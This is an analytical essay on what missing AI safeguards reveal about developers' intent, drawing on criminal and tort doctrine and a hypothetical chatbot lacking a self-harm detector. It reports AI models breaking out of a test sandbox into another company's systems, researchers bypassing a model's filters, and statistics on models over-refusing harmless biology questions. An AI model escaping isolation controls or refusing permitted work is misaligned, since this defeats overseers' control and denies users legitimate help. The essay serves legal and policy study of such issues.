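# When Missing Safety Features Count as Evidence of What AI Developers Intended

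## What gets left out of AI systems, and who decides

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, a filter, a monitor, an isolated test environment or a usage limit. No developer installs every safeguard it could. It never builds some, and it may ship others switched off, remove some after release, or disable them during tests. When something goes wrong, courts, regulators and critics argue about what the missing safeguards show about the developer's intentions. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a lawsuit of November 2026, the state alleges that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while it trains and experiments with its models. OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of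 frontier AI, part II* that it reduces safeguards in such tests to allow full testing of cyber risks.

An omission is the absence of a safeguard that the developer could have had in place. A firm has not omitted a safeguard if nobody yet knows how to make it.

### Where a safeguard can sit

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey from the AI governance research centre GovAI, sorts current practice into three levels: work on the model itself, controls around the deployed model, and evaluations that inform the decision to release it. Dividing safeguards more finely, by where someone would have had to add them, makes it easier to identify what a particular product lacks.

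A developer can first add safeguards during training. A language model learns from an enormous body of text, which the developer can filter beforehand to remove dangerous material. The developer then trains the model further to behave in particular ways, such as refusing when a user asks for the steps to make a nerve agent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, requires a developer that relies on refusals to show that they hold up against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around them.

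A filter is a separate program that checks the text going into or coming out of an AI model. Microsoft runs one alongside the OpenAI models it offers businesses through its Azure cloud service, and when the filter finds harmful content, the customer may get an error message instead of an answer. Because the filter is separate, a developer can add or remove it without retraining the model.

Monitoring works over a longer stretch of time. One question about fertiliser is unremarkable, but two hundred from one account over a month may form a pattern that no filter would catch message by message, and a monitor can flag the account for a human reviewer. This adds substantial overhead, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put at about 20% of computing power for OpenAI's new monitoring.

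Account controls determine who may use the system. Once Microsoft confirms abuse by an Azure customer, it emails the customer, usually gives it a chance to explain or fix the problem, and may suspend or end access if the abuse is severe or continues.

Developers also let customers make some of these choices through settings. Microsoft's 2024 guide *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* explains how a business can choose the severity at which filtering starts. The loosest setting open to everyone allows low- and medium-severity content and blocks only high-severity content. Turning the filter off required Microsoft's approval, and a 2026 answer on Microsoft's help forum describes the same rule.

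Developers can protect everyone else while they train or test a model by isolating it in a sandbox, a set of computers with few or no connections to the outside. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection, and training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. For research jobs, the company can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

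Developers make safety layers overlap on purpose. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a stack of alignment training, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as "defense in depth". A missing filter does not always leave users unprotected, since the developer may have trained the model to do the same job. An outsider who wants to claim a gap has to check how the system behaves for users as well as which safeguards it includes.

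### Kinds of omission

Safeguards go missing in five main ways.

- Never built. The developer has no such safeguard and never had one. OpenAI acknowledged a case of its own in 2025: it had not yet specified the safeguards that it would require for models at the "Critical" level, the highest in its framework, and it undertook to halt development of any such model until it had.
- Removed or weakened. The safeguard was in the product and the developer took it out or turned it down. OpenAI's framework leaves room for this if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then lower its own requirements, but only if it acknowledged the change publicly, judged that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and stayed more protective than the rival.
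- Off by default. The safeguard exists in the product but works only if the customer or user turns it on. In a 2024 version of Microsoft's documentation, the Azure detectors for jailbreaks and for protected text and code were off until a customer enabled them.
- Switched off for testing. A team that wants to know the worst a model can do will often want its refusals out of the way, as OpenAI did in its cybersecurity tests.
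- Promised but missing. The developer has told customers, the public or a regulator that a safeguard is in place, and it isn't.

A single gap can fit two of these descriptions. A promised safeguard may also be one that nobody ever built.

Knowing that a product lacks a safeguard leaves open what its developers were thinking. In a deliberate omission, somebody considered the safeguard and decided against it, perhaps because it was expensive, would raise false alarms or would delay the launch, or because they doubted it would help. In an oversight, nobody considered it, or each team assumed that another team had. A safeguard that the developer installed but that failed is not an omission, although a critic may reply that the developer omitted a better one.

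Real incidents mix these together. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says that it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards and that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. On that account, the controls were a safeguard that failed. The California Attorney General alleges that the test environment was "flawed and exploitable". Both descriptions could be true, and which one a person chooses depends a good deal on how strong they think the isolation should have been.

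A missing safeguard may also begin as an oversight, because the team never thought of it. If an employee then writes a memo about the gap and the team carries on as before, the omission starts to look like a decision, even if it was only a decision to do other things first.

### Who decides

In a large AI laboratory, one department rarely decides alone what to leave out of a system. Researchers train the model, so they largely control what it refuses and how experiments are isolated. Product staff choose what an app shows and which settings a customer gets. Policy staff write the rules for users, lawyers advise on what the law requires, and executives settle disputes and set release dates. The division of responsibility differs between companies and is often unclear from outside.

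OpenAI is a convenient example because it has published a fair amount about its own procedure. OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that write and enforce the usage policies, monitor use, and report what they learn to the model safety teams. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI was seeking a head of preparedness to work across research, policy and product teams and determine when a release needed more safeguards. OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the policy it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union.

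Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on each covered release. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and recommends what should happen, but the chief executive or designee can decide without the group's participation. The person who rejects a safeguard may therefore not be the one who best understood its purpose. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

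OpenAI has since proposed stronger internal checks for training runs. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes guidelines under which a colleague looks for holes in the argument that a run is safe and writes a dissent. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into effect when it published them in September 2026.

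Organisation charts go out of date quickly, so it is hard to say who was responsible for a choice made even a year ago. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that the company broke up its preparedness team in 2026, an account OpenAI disputes. Constantin reported that by August OpenAI was also rewriting the framework the team had worked under.

A larger limit on what these published procedures can explain is how high they set their thresholds for harm. The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a lower threshold, but it still concerns incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI notes that its safety measures also address many harms below that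 level. Even so, a chatbot's bad response to one suicidal user falls far below both thresholds, and the published rules mostly don't specify who would have decided how it responds. At many firms, a product manager probably decides based on a launch date and an engineer's estimate, perhaps with a note from a lawyer.

Identifying who left out a safeguard is harder when a firm builds on another company's model. Microsoft makes its Azure customers responsible for ensuring that their applications comply with its code of conduct. If such an application lacks a safeguard, the model's developer, the cloud provider and the firm that sells the app may each have had a chance to add it.

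### Why outsiders see the gap and not the reason

It is often easy to tell that a safety feature is missing. Anyone can open an account, send a test message and read the reply, or check the settings page. Missing monitoring is harder to spot because ordinary users can't see a working monitor either. The reason a feature is missing is in meeting notes, engineering tickets and people's memories, if anyone recorded it at all.

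In its framework, OpenAI commits to documenting the advisory group's decisions and reasoning internally, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations. The company says it will publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it may redact or summarise this to protect intellectual property or safety. For its more dangerous models, it promises to publish information about the safeguards it has implemented, but it makes no such promise about safeguards it considered and rejected.

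Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a public list of missing safeguards would also help someone planning an attack. But it leaves regulators to judge the product from the outside, and the companies know far more than the officials who might supervise them. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, gave that imbalance as one reason to let courts examine a developer's care case by case, after harm has occurred.

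Developers publish, or at least write, some documents that bear on the question. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply at each level of capability or risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have one. A system card is a report that a developer publishes when it launches a model, describing the model's test results, risks and safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use; *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives a similar definition. Safety cases are familiar from aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described them as something the company was building towards.

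### A companion chatbot with no self-harm detector

Most disputes about omissions start with much less documentation than this. In a hypothetical case, a firm sells a companion chatbot, an app that talks with its subscribers the way a friend might. The app has no self-harm detector, an ordinary subject-specific filter that would check messages for signs of danger and, on finding them, show a helpline number or bring in a trained person. When testers write that they are thinking of hurting themselves, the chatbot carries on with the conversation and offers neither. The settings menu has no option to turn such a feature on, and the firm has published no explanation.

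Those are all the facts an outsider has. Perhaps an engineer proposed a detector and a manager refused to pay for it. The firm may have tried one and dropped it because it kept interrupting people who were quoting song lyrics. Nobody may have raised the subject, or a detector may be half finished and due next month. The product on sale would be the same in each case. What does the absence show about what the developer wanted, knew or accepted?

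## What counts as intent, and whose intent it is

When people say a company intended some harm, they may mean it wanted the harm, or only that it didn't care enough to prevent it. Courts need finer distinctions, since a defendant's state of mind can determine whether a killing is murder, manslaughter or an accident. The best-known American set of distinctions is in section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal law completed in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. Many states have since adapted the code. Civil courts, which hear most lawsuits over products, borrow much of the same vocabulary.

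The code sorts states of mind into purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence, and applies them separately to each element of an offence. Any judgement of how strongly somebody intended something therefore has to specify what they intended. With the companion chatbot, that could be the missing detector or the injury to a subscriber. A manager may have left the detector out deliberately and still have hoped that nobody would get hurt.

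### One missing detector, five states of mind

Suppose a subscriber tells the chatbot that he is thinking of hurting himself, the chatbot continues the conversation as usual, and he then injures himself badly. One product manager had the final say over the app's features. What was her state of mind towards the injury?

Under the code, a person acts purposely towards a result if their "conscious object" is to cause it. The manager would meet this definition only if they left out the detector so that subscribers would come to harm. It is hard to think of a business reason for doing that.

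A person acts knowingly if they are aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not they want it. Suppose the manager wants nobody hurt, but her research team has told her that a detector would prevent one serious injury a year for every 100,000 subscribers. With two million subscribers, she can expect about 20 preventable injuries a year, and the chance of a year without any is about two in a billion. Yet each subscriber's yearly risk is only 0.001%. Read literally, the definition covers her, because she is practically certain that someone will be hurt. It would also cover every large carmaker. In its later restatement of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, the American Law Institute advises courts to limit this reasoning to harm to a particular victim or a small group in one area. That seems right, since otherwise a firm would count as intending injuries simply because it had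 gained enough customers.

Suppose the manager has no figures from the research team, only an engineer's warning that some subscribers may be in serious danger. She believes him but ships the app anyway because the detector would delay the launch. She is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and if doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in her position. Prosecutors can find this hard to prove. *Artificial Guilt*, Just Security's guide to criminal liability for AI, describes how Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto. The state's theory was that executives knew of the design flaw and put cost savings first. The jury acquitted the company.

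If the case also lacks the engineer's warning, nobody has raised the risk and the manager has never thought about it. She is criminally negligent if she should have been aware of it and her failure to notice it was a gross deviation from reasonable care. Civil negligence is easier to prove because it requires only ordinary carelessness.

Finally, suppose that she did think about it, and left the detector out because two psychiatrists she consulted said an automatic helpline message would make distressed people close the app and talk to nobody. The psychiatrists may have been wrong, but she probably fits none of the four definitions, even though the app on sale is the same as in the other four versions.

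Section 2.01 of the code also restricts criminal liability for a failure to act. Unless the failure accompanies some action, it can be a basis for liability only if the offence expressly covers it or the law imposes a duty to act. A prosecutor would probably argue that the firm did act, since it sold the app.

### Side effects

People often foresee harm without aiming at it. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham distinguished the two in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He called a consequence directly intentional if the prospect of producing it helped lead the person to act, and obliquely intentional if the person thought it likely but was not motivated by that prospect.

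Bentham's example was King William II of England, who was out hunting when Sir Walter Tyrrel fatally wounded him. If Tyrrel shot at a stag despite seeing that he was as likely to kill the king, he killed the king with oblique intent. If he shot the king to rob the body, the killing was directly intentional, even if he did not hate the king, because the robbery depended on it.

The chatbot's manager might have left out the detector to save the cost of building it. Any injury is then a side effect, and she would be happy if no subscriber in crisis ever used the chatbot. Or she might have left it out because distressed subscribers talk for hours and giving them a helpline number could lead them to leave. In that case she directly intends to keep distressed people talking, although their injuries are still a side effect. She is after money in both cases, so a critic could easily miss the difference.

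English judges spent decades deciding how likely a side effect must be before it counts as intended. In the 1970s the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the murder conviction of a woman who had burned down a rival's house, killing the rival's children. The trial judge had told the jury that it was enough if she knew death or serious injury was highly probable. The Lords narrowed the test in 1985 and settled on a stricter version in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious harm, but the trial judge let the jury convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords substituted a manslaughter conviction because that phrase blurred the line between intention and recklessness.

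*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) sets out the approved jury direction, under which jurors may find intent only if they feel sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant appreciated this. A standard illustration is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't need the passengers to die, but he knows they will if it explodes. Bentham's Tyrrel had even odds of hitting the king, which is well short of virtual certainty, so a modern court would probably call him reckless.

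Lawyers still disagree about whether this kind of foresight is intent or only evidence of it. Lord Steyn wrote in *Woollin* that under the jury direction "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". But in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), according to a case note from the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, the Court of Appeal held that *Woollin* had not laid down a rule of substantive law. On that reading, jurors may infer intent from foresight but don't have to.

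### Choosing not to look

Suppose an analyst offers to search the chat logs for subscribers who have hurt themselves. His manager suspects there are many and tells him not to look. She doesn't know, but American courts may treat her as though she did, under the doctrine of wilful blindness.

The usual test for wilful blindness comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's 2011 patent case *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The court found enough evidence of both in the conduct of Pentalpha, which had copied all but the cosmetic features of a rival's deep fryer. Pentalpha worked from a model sold overseas, which would not usually carry US patent markings, and when it asked a lawyer whether it was free to sell the fryer, it didn't mention that the design was a copy.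 The court rejected a lower court's looser test, which required only deliberate indifference to a known risk.

The manager who stops the analyst probably meets both conditions. If she suspected the worst but never got round to checking, she might not meet the requirement of deliberate action. The *Model Penal Code* has no such requirement. It treats a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it doesn't. Justice Kennedy dissented in *Global-Tech*, arguing that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy.

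The doctrine would treat the manager as knowing only that subscribers had already hurt themselves. A claimant would still have to argue that the manager knew more injuries would follow.

### Malice without ill will

California's *Civil Code section 3294* lets a claimant seek punitive damages, which punish the defendant on top of compensating the victim, by proving "oppression, fraud, or malice" with clear and convincing evidence. "Malice" is easy to misread because it covers not only an intention to injure but also "despicable conduct" that the defendant carries on with a "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others".

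The Judicial Council of California's model instruction, *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages* (2023), gives jurors a fuller explanation. A defendant acts with knowing disregard if it is aware of the probable dangerous consequences of its conduct and deliberately fails to avoid them. Conduct is despicable if it is so vile, base or contemptible that reasonable people would look down on it.

So the manager who read the engineer's warning and shipped anyway could have acted with malice even if she wished her subscribers well. The jury would also have to find her conduct despicable, which probably excludes a good deal of ordinary corporate risk-taking. But a newspaper reader who sees that a jury found "malice" is likely to imagine something worse than the statute requires.

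### What "they intended it" can mean

People who say a developer "intended" a harm usually conflate three claims: that it wanted the harm (purpose), that it knew the harm would happen (knowledge), and that it accepted a risk of harm (recklessness). An outsider with good evidence that a firm accepted a risk can slip into saying that it wanted the result, particularly because people are quicker to call a bad side effect intentional than a good one.

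Treating knowledge as intent can decide a case. To convict someone of helping another person commit a crime, American prosecutors generally have to prove that the helper wanted the crime to succeed. In 2014 they charged the delivery company FedEx, alleging that it kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings. FedEx pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. They had more success against Backpage, a classified-advertising site, where they could show that staff had rewritten prostitution advertisements to disguise them and had coached the advertisers. Just Security takes the two cases to mean that knowledge, even combined with indifference, is generally not enough for this kind of liability.

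A memo showing that the chatbot firm's managers knew of the danger would be powerful evidence in a claim for punitive damages, but a similar memo might leave much of the case unproved in a prosecution for assisting someone else's crime.

### Can someone intend an omission they never considered?

So far the question has been whether the manager intended the injury. Philosophers have also asked what it takes to omit something intentionally, and Randolph Clarke and Carolina Sartorio have debated this at length.

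Sartorio's account, as Clarke describes it in *Reply to Sartorio*, explains an intentional omission by another omission. The manager omits to commission the detector because she omitted to form an intention to commission it, and the omission to intend was itself intentional. She might have considered the reasons for and against and voluntarily formed no such intention. Clarke finds the idea of intentionally omitting to intend obscure. He also points out that deliberation doesn't guarantee an intentional omission, since a person might weigh the reasons and fail to make up their mind. If a team discusses the detector for an hour and reaches no conclusion, the minutes will show that everybody considered it, but it would still be wrong to say that they decided to leave it out.

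Clarke also doesn't think that deliberation is necessary. A walker who sees a snake crossing the path immediately intends not to take another step, without weighing anything up. *Omissions*, Nelkin and Rickless's review of Clarke's 2014 book, describes his view that the person needs an intention with some relevant content, and that this intention must cause some of what they do instead. The content need not be "don't do it". A manager who decides to ship only the features on a list, knowing that the detector isn't on it, could arguably meet these conditions even if she never deliberated about including it.

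The two philosophers agree that a developer who never thought of the safeguard didn't intentionally omit it.

That doesn't settle whether they are to blame. Clarke gives the example of someone who promises to buy milk on the way home and forgets. The forgetting wasn't intentional, but Clarke suggests that a person can be blameworthy for such a lapse if they acted freely and their lack of awareness fell below a standard that applies to them, given their abilities and situation. Sceptics reply that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if they are to blame for the ignorance itself, which sceptics think is rare. Nelkin and Rickless worry instead about Clarke's suggestion that a person's past success helps to set the standard, because someone who has seldom used a perfectly good memory would then face a very low one. Similarly, a firm that had always neglected safety reviews could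 cite that record in its defence.

The developer who chose not to look is a harder case. The manager who stopped the analyst thought about searching the logs and decided against it, so she intentionally omitted the search. Whether she also intentionally omitted the detector depends on whether she had thought of it. If her only thought was "I'd rather not know", she may not have considered remedies. Wilful blindness would let a court treat her as knowing about the injuries, but not as having decided to omit the detector.

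### Whose mind counts

The example is too easy because it assumes a single manager with the final say. In a real company, different people may have the knowledge and the authority.

Under the identification doctrine, English criminal courts have traditionally held that a company has a state of mind only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind and will" has it. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a branch advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had only full-price packs on the shelf, and the branch manager had failed to check. The House of Lords held that the manager was not Tesco's directing mind, so the manager's carelessness was not the company's, and Tesco escaped conviction. The doctrine tends to favour big companies, whose directors are furthest from everyday decisions.

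The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made it easier to convict organisations of economic crimes such as fraud. If a senior manager commits one while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the organisation is guilty too. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, set out to extend the rule to all criminal offences. The chatbot's product manager would probably qualify as a senior manager if the app were the firm's only product, but probably not if it were one of a hundred.

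California draws a similar line for punitive damages. An officer, a director or a "managing agent" must have acted with malice, or have authorised the malicious conduct or approved it afterwards. The Judicial Council of California describes a managing agent as an employee whose decisions "ultimately determine corporate policy". Supervising a large staff doesn't by itself make someone a managing agent, and executives can't approve conduct afterwards if they never knew about it. A junior engineer's knowledge of wrongdoing therefore doesn't help the claimant unless the engineer told someone at that level.

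American federal criminal law is broader. A company can be guilty because of what an ordinary employee did in the course of the job, and under the collective knowledge doctrine a court may add together what several employees knew. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for a smaller sum, and the bank failed to file the reports the law required for large cash transactions. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules and others knew the rest, the bank knew them all. The appeal court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among employees and could otherwise escape liability by pleading that no single employee knew everything.

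At the chatbot firm, support staff might know that subscribers write about self-harm, an engineer might know that no filter checks their messages, and a tester might know that the chatbot never offers a helpline. None of them has talked to the others. If we combine what they each know, the firm knows that it is leaving people in crisis without help.

Critics object that pooling employees' states of mind invents one that nobody had. The objection is weaker against knowledge than against purpose. It makes some sense to say that an organisation has information if its staff could assemble it by talking to each other, and a firm that discourages such conversations deserves little sympathy. But several employees' innocent aims can't be combined into a guilty one. The court in *Bank of New England* itself treated wilfulness as a separate matter, which the jury could find from the bank's flagrant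 indifference to its duties. In 2010 another federal appeal court, in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation*, refused to let the government pool scattered knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

### Intent as a tool for allocating responsibility

In *The Phantom Agent*, a 2026 law article, Gervais and Nay defend the law's use of invented states of mind. They argue that legal intent is best understood as "a normative tool for allocating responsibility". They call the pooling of employees' knowledge a legal fiction, which courts justify by the need to hold powerful organisations to account. They find the same approach in contract law. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed away his farm said he had been joking, but the court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had conveyed a serious offer.

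They are mainly interested in who should answer for what AI systems do. In one experiment, they gave an AI agent the job of building a web server and sabotaged its work in various ways over fifty trials. It sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. They argue that as such evidence accumulates, firms that release AI agents into risky settings without adequate safeguards will find it harder to claim that the results surprised them. They add that a firm's failure to run available stress tests in such settings may support an inference that it was aware of the danger. That inference seems hasty under *Global-Tech*, where the defendant must already have believed that the fact was highly probable and must have acted to avoid confirming it, which is different from skipping a test because it costs too much.

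A more basic objection is that if courts find intent because doing so puts responsibility in a useful place, their findings are no evidence of what anyone was actually aiming at. Gervais and Nay could accept this, since they say the legal question is whether treating conduct as intentional is justified. But it is a serious drawback in criminal law, where they agree that intent is a foundation for moral blame.

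Their account also fits the doctrine of collective knowledge well but fits *Woollin* badly, because the Lords insisted in that case that murder depends on what was actually in the defendant's mind. A jury that infers a man's purpose from his conduct is trying to discover a fact about him, and it can get that fact wrong. A jury that adds up what the support staff, the engineer and the tester knew may have excellent reasons for making the chatbot firm pay, but it won't have learned what the manager was thinking when she approved the app.

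## When an absence is evidence of intent

Nobody outside the chatbot firm can see what its manager was thinking, so a critic who starts from the missing self-harm detector has to infer it. The full argument has five premises.

1. The safeguard was absent.
2. It was feasible and would have worked.
3. The developer knew of the harm and of the remedy.
4. Someone with authority chose to do without the safeguard.
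5. Innocent explanations fit the facts worse.

The conclusion is that the developer knew of the harm and accepted it. In the *Model Penal Code*'s terms, that is usually recklessness, or knowledge if injury was practically certain. To show that the developer wanted anyone hurt, a critic would need further evidence, such as signs that it stood to gain from the injuries themselves. People often argue as though the first premise were enough, but the US Supreme Court rejected that reasoning for copyright cases in *Grokster* (2005).

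### Testing the premises

A tester sees only how the whole system behaves, so a safety feature that seems absent may exist. The chatbot firm might have a monitor that alerts a trained reviewer after several worrying conversations, and the tester might have closed the account after one. The tester may also have been unlucky. If a detector catches each message about self-harm independently with a 30% chance, it will miss ten in a row about 3% of the time. If the chance is only 5%, it will miss all ten about 60% of the time.

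Some safeguards are also less strict than a tester expects. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, put biology questions to 19 language models and found that nine of the 18 leading ones tended to give hedged, partial answers to the riskiest questions. Someone counting only flat refusals would have missed this. A critic can resolve most of these doubts by varying the wording, using several accounts and testing over a few weeks. An engineer's testimony would probably settle the rest.

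A developer may admit that a safety feature was missing but deny that adding it would have helped. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, points out that a claimant must show the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, which is harder if the developer argues that extra safety measures could not have prevented it. The chatbot firm could say that a man in crisis would have ignored a helpline number. Choi also writes that the law wouldn't expect a reasonable developer to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. But a firm can't excuse itself by matching its competitors if the whole industry is careless. The best evidence here would be a rival's detector that was on sale at the time. If an expert ran it on the injured subscriber's messages and it flagged some sent a week before the injury, the firm could argue only that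 he would have ignored the helpline number.

The manager's intent depends more on what she believed than on what was true. If she thought a detector would prevent injuries and rejected it to save money, she accepted those injuries, even if researchers later showed that such detectors are useless. She did not accept them if she rejected a good detector that she wrongly thought was useless. Proof that a safeguard works is therefore evidence of her state of mind only to the extent that she had seen similar proof.

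Developers accused of knowing about the harm can reasonably reply that everyone in the industry knows some users are suicidal, which is different from knowing that a particular app leaves its subscribers in danger. To meet this objection, a critic needs specific, dated evidence, such as a parent's complaint or an analysis of the firm's chat logs, and some sign that the person who made the decision read it. The critic also has to show that the firm knew of the remedy, because support staff might forward hundreds of distressing messages to a manager who has never heard of a self-harm detector.

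A firm can lack a safeguard without anyone having chosen to do without it. A ticket proposing a detector can sit in a queue for a year while staff deal with work that seems more urgent. Meeting minutes, a refused budget request or a ticket closed with a stated reason would show a choice, provided the person who made it was senior enough. Repeated postponement is harder to classify, but if one director moved the detector to the next quarter's plan four times, having read new complaints each time, it seems fair to call that a choice.

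The comparison with innocent explanations has a different weakness, because outsiders can compare only the explanations they have thought of, and the firm holds nearly all the records that would show which is true. The firm can also come up with an explanation afterwards, with a lawyer's help. A reason written down before the injury is much stronger evidence than the same reason in a court filing. If a court orders the firm to disclose its records and nothing turns up, the explanations that should have produced paperwork become less plausible.

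### Innocent explanations and their traces

A developer could have left out the detector for at least seven innocent reasons, and most of them would leave a trace.

- The safeguard did not work. Engineers who tried it would have test results, an abandoned prototype and probably a few exasperated messages about it.
- It blocked too much legitimate use. The firm would have measured false alarms or collected complaints about them, and might have tried a looser setting before giving up.
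- It invaded privacy. A self-harm monitor reads some of the most intimate messages a person will ever send. A firm with this worry would have a privacy review or legal advice on file, and it would be careful with messages elsewhere too. If it mines the same conversations to target advertising, the explanation is hard to believe.
- It cost too much. There would be a supplier's quote or an estimate of the extra computing power. A firm may hesitate to produce such a document, since jurors can react badly to one that weighs money against injuries.
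- Another layer covered the risk. A design document would name the other layer, and somebody would have tested the product without the detector. In the chatbot's case, the testers' transcripts count heavily against this, because no layer responded to them.
- It would have spoiled a measurement. There would be a test plan and a date for switching the safeguard back on. The problem is real: *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how safeguards cut the score of Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model from the AI developer Anthropic, from 93.18% to 55.56% on a set of graduate-level science questions. For an app already on sale, this explanation would make sense only if the firm were running a trial in which some subscribers did get the detector.
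- Nobody thought of it. This would leave no document at all, and neither would a firm that was careful about what it put in writing.

That last explanation is the hardest to check. A critic can look at whether rivals had detectors, whether the trade press had covered them and whether anyone had written to the firm suggesting one. A critic can also look at how quickly the firm acted once it learned of the problem. If it added a detector three weeks after the first complaint, it probably hadn't thought of one before. If it took two years, its earlier ignorance matters less, because it knew about the problem for most of that time.

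Cost is easier to check, but it changes quickly. In 2025 Anthropic described filters to stop people from using its Claude models to make weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they raised computing costs by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, gives the overhead as 23% and acknowledges that this and the wrongly refused requests limited the system's practical use. One improved design would have added another 50% to computing costs. The researchers then used a lightweight check to screen every conversation and pass only suspicious ones to the expensive filter, which cut the total overhead to about 1%. A firm could reasonably have rejected such a filter as too expensive in 2025, but it would need a different reason once the cheaper version became available.

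### How often filters block harmless requests

Over-blocking is probably the explanation developers can support with the most published figures, though the figures vary widely. Anthropic's first filters raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The newer version refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use on one of Anthropic's models.

Even rates like these can make a detector look bad to the people running it. Suppose one in every 1,000 messages sent to the companion chatbot signals real danger, and a detector catches 90% of those. In a million messages, it would correctly flag 900. With a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, it would also flag about 3,800 harmless messages, so four in every five alarms would be false. At 0.05%, there would be about 500 false alarms, a little over a third of all alarms. The danger rate and the catch rate are invented, and the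 false-alarm rates come from a filter for a different subject, but the calculation shows how a manager could honestly conclude that a detector mostly interrupts people who are fine.

Developers of more powerful models have accepted far more over-blocking. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Requests that triggered them went to a weaker model instead of being refused outright. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its filters to catch requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding work.

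The highest refusal rates for harmless requests come from specialised work. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener and colleagues wrote 141 questions about designing proteins, in 47 sets of three. Each set kept the task the same but took the protein from a harmless human source, a dangerous germ, or a toxin or germ under tighter control. They asked each of 19 models every question five times. Overall, the models refused 20.0% of the harmless versions. Thirteen refused 6% or fewer, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 91.5%.

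Those percentages are much higher than Anthropic's 0.05% mainly because they have a different denominator. Few people ask a chatbot to design a protein, so a filter can frustrate most biologists while barely changing the average rate across all users. A developer that cites over-blocking as its reason for omitting a safeguard should give the rate for the people the safeguard would have affected.

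*RefusalBench* also partly supports both sides of the argument about strictness. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless questions as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, although both refused every question in the riskiest group. A developer could reasonably decline to add a filter that only increased refusals of harmless questions. But xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the riskiest group and only 3.0% of the harmless one, so heavy over-blocking isn't inevitable. The chatbot firm's excuse is even weaker, because its app could respond to a false alarm by showing a helpline number and continuing the conversation.

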